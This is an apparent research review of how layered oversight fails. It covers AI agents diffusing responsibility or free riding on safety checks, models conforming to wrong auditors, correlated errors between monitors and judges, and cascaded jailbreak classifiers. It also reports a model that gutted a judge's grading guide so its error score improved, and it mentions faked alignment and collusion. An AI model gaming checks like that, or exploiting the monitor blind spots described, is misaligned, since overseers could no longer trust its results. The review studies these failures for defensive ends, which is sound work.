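The division of labour is a bigger difficulty. Each coder had instructions to build one module, so a coder who never ran the complete program may just have been following them. That would count as diffusion of responsibility only if the coder was relying on someone else to run it. The coders also worked at the same time, so some may have finished before there was a complete program to run. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would give every coder the same module and tell half of them that a colleague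 will test the whole program and the other half that nobody will.

One of the less successful remedies comes closer to isolating diffusion. The researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and that it should test the system from end to end and fix any safety problem in anyone's module. This did not reliably close the gap, but giving much the same duty to a single coder often did, which is the pattern that diffusion of responsibility predicts.

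Making one agent responsible was not always enough. In another version, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who alone decided how to respond. This failed too, perhaps because coders who had not run the program had nothing to report and the manager could not edit the code. The safety lead may have succeeded as much because it could examine and change the whole program as because it alone was answerable. Naumov and Tao's theorem cannot settle this because it does not account for effort.

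In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) kept the agents' work the same but varied the wording of their instructions. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods in a shop, and each could raise an alarm if the paperwork looked wrong. Some instructions made each agent individually responsible for flagging problems and forbade it to delegate that duty, while others described the duty as shared. Arslan also varied the number of companies in the chain (one, three or six).

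Before collecting the data, Arslan predicted that shared responsibility would reduce reporting more in longer chains of companies. Neither GPT-4.1 mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this pattern in 345,600 requests to each model. This is good evidence against an effect that grows with the number of parties, but describing responsibility as shared could still have the same effect at every chain length. The agents also never saw each other's reports, so none could rely on an earlier agent's approval.

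The sepsis experiment is also an imperfect guide to AI oversight because most of its agents were building something, whereas a monitor or reviewer mainly checks work. The safest lesson is that splitting a job into parts can leave nobody examining the whole, even when every part has its own reviewer. A company could make the same mistake if it had one classifier for commands and another for web pages, but nothing that followed an agent's work from start to finish. The five models also all came from one developer, Anthropic, and the earlier results with GPT models suggest that other developers' models could behave differently.

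Even a clear diffusion effect might have a different cause in models than in people. Models' training data probably includes descriptions of the bystander effect, so they could be imitating it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appeared in AI agents only when the prompt named the experiment. Its bystander experiments are still at the planning stage.

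### Paying for someone else's safety check

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to test whether AI agents, like players in the volunteer's dilemma, weigh what they would lose by acting. An agent can answer an easy question and keep 0.35 points. It can instead give up those points, pay a fee to learn which of another agent's options is unsafe, and post a warning.

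In the simplest version, Malenfant scripted the other agent so that checking always led the team to succeed. Success was worth one point in total, of which the agent deciding whether to check received only a share. With a fee of 0.10, that agent gives up 0.45 points in total to check, so it benefits only if its share is above 45%. The team still benefits from the check when the agent's share is lower.

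GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation almost exactly. It never checked when its share was slightly too small to make checking worthwhile, and always checked when its share was slightly larger. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, checking 15% of the time just below it and every time just above. But across all shares and fees, it checked in 46% of the cases where checking lost it points. Claude Fable 5 did so in 98% of such cases, and in its explanations it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

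Fable 5 was less generous when it played the full game without a scripted partner. It checked 56% of the time when checking was free and 6% when the fee was 0.15. So the same model can look selfless or selfish depending on how the researcher sets up the choice.

The game shows that some models will free ride when a prompt states how much checking lowers their score and how little they gain from it. A monitor in a real oversight stack normally has no such score, but a developer could create a similar incentive by training it with a penalty for using time or computing power and giving it credit only for the whole stack's results. Team-only scoring of this kind made people loaf in the monitoring experiments, so individual credit would be the obvious remedy to try.

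### Agreeing with auditors who are wrong

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) used 22,500 trials to test how models respond to other reviewers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had to find an identification number by linking three facts hidden among computer logs. Every prompt also contained a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess.

In most trials, the prompt said that one, two, three or five named AI auditors would evaluate the answer and correct any errors. The auditors did not exist. The prompt gave no opinion for a single auditor, but it said that groups of two or more had all agreed already on the wrong number. The researchers placed the puzzle in three kinds of background text: general research questions, software bug reports and conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

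| Model and background text | No auditor | One auditor, no stated opinion | Two auditors, both wrong | Five auditors, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, research questions | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, bug reports | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research questions | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bug reports | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
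| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, research questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug reports | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversations | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Claude adopted the wrong number once in 7,500 trials, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini often adopted it. However, when the background was conversations, Claude found the right number only about half the time, even without auditors.

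Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect and describe the models as loafing, but conformity explains most of it better. The column with one auditor is closest to a test of diffusion, because the model has been told that someone will check its work but has no opinion to copy. Accuracy in that column changed by at most four points in eight of the nine rows. Accuracy collapsed when the prompt included a statement that the auditors had agreed on a wrong answer. Five auditors also usually lowered accuracy less than two did, whereas diffusion should get worse as the group grows. That comparison is only suggestive, because the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

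The models' written reasoning is also evidence against loafing, because a loafing model would have skipped the work. When two auditors were wrong about a puzzle set among bug reports, GPT-5.4 still cited much of the evidence it needed. Its use of evidence scored 3.4 out of 5, but its final answer was right only 23% of the time. In many of these trials, it had apparently worked out the right number and then reported the auditors' number instead.

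The exception is GPT-5.4 with conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25% after the prompt mentioned one auditor with no stated opinion. The model mostly ignored the wrong number, adopting it in only 7% of these trials, so copying does not explain the drop. The drop could be real loafing, or the extra instructions could have distracted the model from the puzzle. The other rows do not completely rule out loafing either, because many scores were close to 100% before any auditor appeared, and a model could try slightly less hard at an easy puzzle and still solve it.

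Conformity is a problem for oversight even when every reviewer works hard, because one mistaken verdict can spread through the layers of review. In simulations, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that conformity can push groups of individually well-behaved agents into stable misaligned states (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*).

Agents do not always yield to pressure. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), AI agents acting as financial auditors estimated an account balance, and then a client or a partner in the audit firm asked for a lower figure. No model yielded significantly to the client, and only two open-weight models yielded to the partner. Making an estimate first may have helped the agents resist, but the task and the kind of pressure also differed from those in the identification puzzle.

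### An auditor that repeats what it reads

Arslan used the supply-chain simulation to examine a more realistic kind of influence, in which an AI auditor reads other agents' reports. A fault entered the chain at one of the first five steps, and the auditor had to identify which one. Each agent reported what it had observed and, if it had raised an alarm, named the step it suspected.

The auditor mostly chose from the steps that the agents had suggested. In about 60% of the GPT-4.1 mini cases, no agent had suggested the right step, and the auditor then found it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five steps. The same auditor was capable of finding the right step in these cases, and did so 60% of the time when given the original paperwork.

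The auditor also repeated false alarms. In the 7,996 cases where there was no fault and no agent had raised an alarm, it accused no one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34% of cases with one of the two models running the chain and 63% with the other.

Arslan then deleted the clause that named the suspected step and left the observations in place. Accuracy rose from 4% to 45% in cases where no agent had suggested the right step, but fell from 71% to 56% where one had. Hiding the earlier conclusions made the check more independent of them, but also removed useful information. By these figures, the deletion improves overall accuracy if the agents' suggestions omit the right step more than about a quarter of the time. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 give almost the same threshold.

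The trade-off was different in a second simulation, in which several companies delivered software. Hiding the conclusions raised accuracy by 48 to 61 points when the suggestions were wrong, with no clear loss when they were right. When pairs of people searched simulated mammograms, hiding the first checker's marks had made little difference to how many targets the pair found. A company that wants one AI system to audit another would therefore need to test both showing and hiding the first system's conclusions on its own cases, including some in which the first system is wrong.

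## Tests of whether stacked AI safeguards fail together

Two classifiers with fixed weights can miss the same problems, even though the presence of one can't make the other less thorough. Researchers can measure this correlated failure by running both classifiers on the same cases and counting how often both fail. Software engineers used this method long before language models existed.

### Programs written separately

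By the 1980s, some safety-critical systems ran two programs that separate teams had written from the same requirements. The Airbus A310 used a pair to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. With three or more programs, a majority vote can decide the output. Engineers expected a large gain in reliability because they assumed the programs would fail independently.

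Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

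Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed the experiment.

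The students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest. This suggests that checkers fail together, even if they never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all problems are hard, and a reviewer misses 18% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. If two such reviewers worked separately, 1.64% of problems would get past both, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

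### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile requirements to AI coding agents. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

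Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem, working out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If one program fails on such an input, another picked at random from the other 47 has a 36% chance of failing too, although the average program fails on only 0.04% of inputs.

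Changing the agent system made little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. These averages somewhat overstate the usual benefit of voting, because one bad program caused more than half of all the failures and any two good ones could outvote it.

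*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. It measures *redundancy effectiveness*, which is the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected if the models failed independently. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), votes among five models achieved less than half of that expected gain, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

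In most oversight stacks, a single layer can block an action without a vote. The 36% figure is more relevant to these stacks than the voting results because it estimates how often a second layer misses what the first missed.

### Wrong answers that models share

Coding is only one task, and the missile experiment used a single set of requirements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors across many subjects. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions).

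When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

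Models could choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict, even if they shared no training data, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a shared error does the same damage to oversight whatever its cause. Suppose a judge model gets 20% of questions wrong, regardless of which ones the other model gets wrong. On a test with four options, if the judge's wrong answers were random, it would accept about 7% of the other model's wrong answers. If the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would accept 12%. It would accept more if both models tended to get the same questions wrong.

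Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate, but it shows that extra screeners add little when they rank people alike.

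### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Simple agreement would be a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

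similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A CAPA score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65.

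One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the small Qwen model had done worse on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stack of better models can still miss fewer problems. Suppose two weak monitors each miss 20% of problems, and the second misses 30% of what the first missed. Together they miss 6%. If two stronger monitors each miss 5%, and the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 2.5%. Adding the second monitor makes less difference in the stronger pair.

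Both studies are from 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact figures may be out of date. Neither study made a model less similar to its judge while keeping its ability the same, which would be the best way to show that similarity causes the higher marks.

To test whether a company should avoid using a judge from the same family as the model it checks, researchers could have judges from several families grade the same work and compare their grades with a trusted answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running agents and judges from one family, but does not make this comparison. In one failure it describes, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5 while another model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the entire grading guide with a placeholder, so the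 judge produced no usable ratings and the surrounding software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the typical reference score was close to 3.

That could have happened with judges from any family. Also, people had provided reference scores for only 15 of the 54 collections of code. A model tuned on their ratings had scored the rest, so for most of the test Wahi was measuring whether one model agreed with another.

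### Training methods with the same weak points

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which methods of making models safe would fail under the same conditions. This was a theoretical analysis, not an experiment. They considered seven methods, including these five:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
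- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.

The table shows which conditions could defeat each method, in Dung and Mai's judgment.

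| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
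| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive and fit easily into current practice, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail at once. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

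The other two methods, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, appear to have fewer weak points but would cost much more. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, people break difficult tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification in their table as free of the risks of faked behaviour and collusion, but they warn in their text that it may be prone to both, so its apparent advantage is uncertain.

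A "yes" means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two methods with a "yes" for the same condition could still fail on different occasions. The methods all act on the same model, so a company that trains a model with three of them gets one better-trained layer rather than three layers. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other checks on a finished model, but suggested that these could add useful protection because they work so differently from training methods.

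### One family as builder, defender and tester

Ghanem applies the same concern to software. One model may write a program, another may look for insecure code in it, and a third may try to break in. If all three belong to one family, they may all treat the same flaw as normal, so the second and third may miss it when the first introduces it. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it across all three roles.

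Organisations usually judge independence by who does the checking. One industry standard asks whether the checkers are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Ghanem points out that two separate companies could satisfy it while using the same model, or models that learned from the same public code. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly:

coincident-failure ratio = (checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws) / (checker's miss rate on flaws planted independently)

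If a checker misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the flaws that the builder introduced, the ratio of the miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the builder and checker fail independently. But the ratio would also rise if the builder's flaws were subtler than the planted ones. A checker from another model family could help settle this. If it also misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the builder's flaws are probably hard for any model to spot.

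The ratio is specific to each pair of builder and checker models, so Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever either model changes. Human reviewers need the same scrutiny, because a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is no longer checking independently.

Tools that don't rely on a language model can provide some of the missing independence. A program that detects memory errors, for instance, doesn't use learned patterns of what normal code looks like. But it finds only the kinds of fault that its makers planned for, and it can't detect errors in the requirements. Ghanem sees a sign of such errors in the failures that Ron and colleagues found, though the most common mistake in those failures was bad geometry, which a correct reference program exposed.

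### Safeguards that covered each other's gaps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found two safeguards with different weak points. They wanted to keep models with freely downloadable weights from helping anyone make biological weapons, and tested the models with questions on related but less dangerous biology.

The researchers wanted to keep models with freely downloadable weights from helping anyone make biological weapons, and they tested the models with questions on related but less dangerous biology.

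O'Brien and colleagues tested two safeguards. Data filtering removed documents on risky biology before training, so the model never learned the material. Circuit breaking, a later round of training, scrambled the model's internal processing of risky topics. Filtering held up well when the researchers trained the finished model further, but circuit breaking soon wore off, even when the extra training used harmless text. However, a filtered model could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and circuit breaking largely prevented this.

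Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. One would expect this when one layer removes knowledge and the other interferes with its use. But no combination withstood an attack that exploited both weaknesses together.

### A first stage tuned for a second

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that read each reply together with its prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. One layer that sees the whole exchange may therefore do better than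 two that each see part of it, although testers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference could be chance.

To save money, Cunningham and colleagues ran a smaller classifier first and sent only the exchanges it flagged to a larger one. The single classifier cost 50% more to run than this pair. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to steps that needed more.

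The small classifier flagged about 10% of traffic, which would have made it unusable if every flag had led to a refusal. Because a flag only led to a second check, the engineers could make the classifier sensitive enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the single classifier, and the system cost less than a fifth as much, partly because of other efficiency improvements.

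In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model being guarded. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system then combines the probe and classifier scores with nearly equal weight. The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe flags.

On about 7,000 exchanges from attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. All of them were trained on similar data, so the advantage probably comes from reading the model's internal activity as well as the text.

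### When relying on the next stage is a mistake

The engineers relied on the second stage to clear up false alarms. Like the slower stage of Claude Code's transcript classifier, it could not catch anything that the first stage missed. For a cascade in which the second stage makes the final decision, the calculation is:

share of harmful exchanges blocked = (share the first stage flags) × (share of those that the second stage refuses)

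If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second refuses 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93%. Making the first stage more sensitive is sound here, provided that someone tests the whole cascade. Lowering its sensitivity because a more accurate classifier comes next would be a mistake, since no later stage would catch the extra misses.

A well-tuned first stage can cause problems if the second stage goes offline or a company removes it to save money. In the production system, refusing everything the probe flagged would raise refusals from 0.05% to about 5.5% of traffic. Users would complain, and the company might respond by making the probe less sensitive. If the software instead let flagged exchanges through, the cascade would block nothing.

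O'Brien and colleagues' data filter illustrates the safer kind of failure, in which losing a stage makes the filter remove more text. A list of risky terms flagged documents, and a classifier then decided which of them to keep. For the last phase of training, the two stages together removed 5.0% of documents. The list alone removed 9.4%, which included more harmless text but also everything the two stages would have caught.

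Replacing a stage can cause subtler problems. A new classifier may score on a different scale, so the old thresholds and weights would no longer fit. The probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so upgrading that model could weaken the first stage even if nobody changes the filters. A company can check for these problems by retesting the whole cascade after each change and sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second stage. People should also check some of that sample, in case both stages miss the same things.

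None of these studies varied what a layer's engineers believed about the other layers, so they can't show whether engineers take less care when they expect another check. The engineers in Cunningham and colleagues' study knew a second stage would follow, but they used that knowledge to make a deliberate trade-off and then tested the result. To look for reduced care, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same classifier and tell only one group that another classifier will check everything the first one lets through. They could then compare the thresholds the groups choose and how many missed cases each group examines before approving the classifier for use.

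## Double checks observed in hospitals, software teams and AI use

For decades, hospitals have required nurses to double-check medicines, so they show how people behave when a second check is routine and a missed error can hurt someone. Software teams and users of AI agents leave similar records. Researchers have less control in these settings than in a laboratory, because people often choose what to check.

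### Two nurses and one dose

In a medication double check, a second nurse confirms the medicine before the first nurse gives it to the patient. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as the name of the drug to confirm.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how nurses carry out these checks. In one of them, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers, who had trained as nurses or pharmacists, recorded what each child received and how any second check was done, but did not see the children's charts. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then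 compared the records with the charts. Errors included wrong drugs, doses and infusion rates, as well as departures from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1.0%) got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and the remaining 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none. The policy described the procedure step by step and included a flow chart, so vague rules don't explain these results.

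| Hospital policy | Full double check done? | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | Yes | 3,332 | 72 | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| | No | 231 | 71 | |
| Check optional | Yes | 416 | 29 | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| | No | 1,161 | 37 | |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double check, after adjusting for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances. A figure below 1 means fewer errors with the check. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and errors where the hospital required a double check, but significantly fewer errors in doses that nurses chose to double-check.

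Neither result shows how careful anyone was. Westbrook and colleagues counted the errors that remained at the end, not how many the first nurse made or the second caught. A required check would look useless if the second nurse approved everything without checking, or if the first nurse had become careless and the second caught only the extra errors that resulted.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Some of that time may have been spent waiting while the first nurse prepared the medicine. Still, the length of the checks suggests that many primed checks failed because both nurses started from the same assumption, not because the second nurse was in a hurry.

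The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether the procedure in the hospital's policy would have worked. In Cymek's mammogram experiment, where the second checker could not see the first result, pairs found far more targets than one person did.

### Why the optional checks looked better

The evidence that required and optional checks differ in effect is weak. The range for required checks (0.65 to 1.21) includes the 0.71 found for optional ones. A rough test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference, so it could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it may be because required checks turn into a ritual, while nurses who choose to check pay attention.

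The medicines also differed. Nurses could choose whether to double-check products such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, which the hospital considered less risky. Almost 30% of the doses with a required check were given into a vein, compared with none of those with an optional check. Checking the prepared medicine may not catch a nurse later injecting it too fast. When the check was optional, most of the apparent benefit came from a drop in wrong doses, from 29 to 17 per 100. A second person with the chart can spot a wrong dose fairly easily.

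Nurses were more likely to choose a double check if they had less than two years' experience, were not multitasking, or were working after 6 p.m. Nurses who aren't multitasking probably make fewer errors anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for these factors, but they could not adjust for how sure a nurse felt. If nurses requested double checks for doses they were unsure about, those doses were riskier than average, and the real benefit of double-checking was larger than it appeared.

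The same problem affects the required checks. The 231 doses without a full check are an odd comparison group, because nurses may have skipped the check when they were confident and the task was simple. Those doses would then have been safer than average, and this would hide some of the benefit of checking the others.

In interviews reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, Dutch nurses said they were more likely to ask a colleague to check their work when the calculation was difficult, the medicine dangerous or the patient's condition complex, and less likely when they knew the medicine well. Asking for checks when in doubt can be a sensible way to allocate care, but it misses errors made with confidence. A reviewer who feels sure that an AI agent's command is harmless won't ask for a second opinion on it.

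### Other hospitals and other industries

A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies looked at whether double checks prevented harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence of a benefit, which does not rule one out.

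*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison that found a small benefit from double-checking. Errors occurred in 2.98 of every 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. If the first nurse was equally careful with and without a second checker, the second nurse caught only about 29% of the errors the first had missed. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the gain mattered in practice.

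A simulation described by Westbrook and colleagues was more favourable to double-checking. Researchers planted medication errors and randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to double-check or single-check. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried them. A second checker can therefore lead the first to drop a correct suspicion, an effect that could not be detected from the accuracy scores in the rail control experiment.

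Second checks can also fail because they leave out the step that is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when two nurses did their double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In the other 15, their check did not cover that step. A checklist could help with the omitted steps, but it would do little when nurses check a step and miss the error. The study used simulated emergencies, in which people have less time than on an ordinary ward.

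In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) looked for studies outside healthcare and found only nine. Two were about aviation, three used tasks from chemical manufacturing, and four tested proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of these studies.

This adds less evidence against double checks than it seems to, because the aviation and chemical studies probably overlap with the laboratory simulations by Skitka, Manzey, Cymek and their colleagues, and so should not count twice. Small experiments can also miss a real advantage, as the 2016 chemical plant simulation may have done.

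### What nurses say about relying on each other

Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 oncology nurses in three Swiss hospitals, who double-checked every chemotherapy drug. Nearly all (94%) were convinced that the checks helped. About half (49%) agreed that a double check means shared responsibility. Fifteen percent admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some of their colleagues did.

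The last two figures may differ because people notice other people's lapses more readily than their own, or because they are reluctant to admit their own. The 15% may therefore be too low, as participants in the seizure experiment also denied that other listeners had influenced them. Many respondents could also have been describing the same careless nurse.

However, two-thirds of the nurses said they were particularly vigilant when a medicine required a double check, because they assumed it must be dangerous. A required check can therefore act as a warning to the first nurse, even if it also reassures them that someone else will look. The survey can't show which effect is larger, since it measured beliefs rather than errors.

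Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that stopped requiring double checks. Its nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and said checking alone made them feel more accountable. This fits diffusion of responsibility, though nurses who feel more accountable don't necessarily make fewer errors.

People miss many checks for reasons other than leaving the work to someone else. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses blamed interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Junior nurses also hesitated to ask senior ones for fear of seeming to question their expertise. At a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps over 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Recalculating the dose is probably one of the more demanding steps, and it is one where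 independence matters most.

Attempts to make nurses check more often had very different results:

- A rehabilitation hospital in the United States introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. Documented double checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72%.
- A Malaysian unit for newborn babies retrained its nurses with lectures, posters and a written procedure. Second checks of dose calculations fell from 79% to 5%, which the researchers put down to a shortage of available colleagues and a reluctance to interrupt them.
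- An American children's hospital built the check into the pause that staff already took before a procedure. Two-person checks of infusion pump settings rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

Only the last of these projects reported errors that the check had stopped. A second nurse's signature on a sticker may show only that the nurse signed. If a company requires two people to approve an AI agent's riskier actions but gives the second person no time to review them, its approval records could have the same problem.

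### Naming one reviewer at Meta

At Meta, at least one other engineer must accept a code change before it can proceed. The author can request a review from a particular person or a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that requests to teams were slow because each member thought someone else would take them.

They tested this by randomly splitting 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In one group, whenever an author sent a change only to a team, the software also assigned it to a named person. It picked that person at random from the three it ranked most suitable, based partly on who had worked on the same files or reviewed the author's code before. In the other group, such changes went only to the team.

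Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, counting the wait for a reviewer but not the author's time spent on revisions. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but changes that already had a reviewer did not take significantly longer.

The experiment measured speed but did not count the bugs that reviewers found or the faulty changes that got through. Rigby and colleagues did check how long reviewers spent looking at each change, in case reviewers had begun to approve code without reading it, and found no significant difference. But reviewers can spend the same time looking at a page while paying more or less attention to it.

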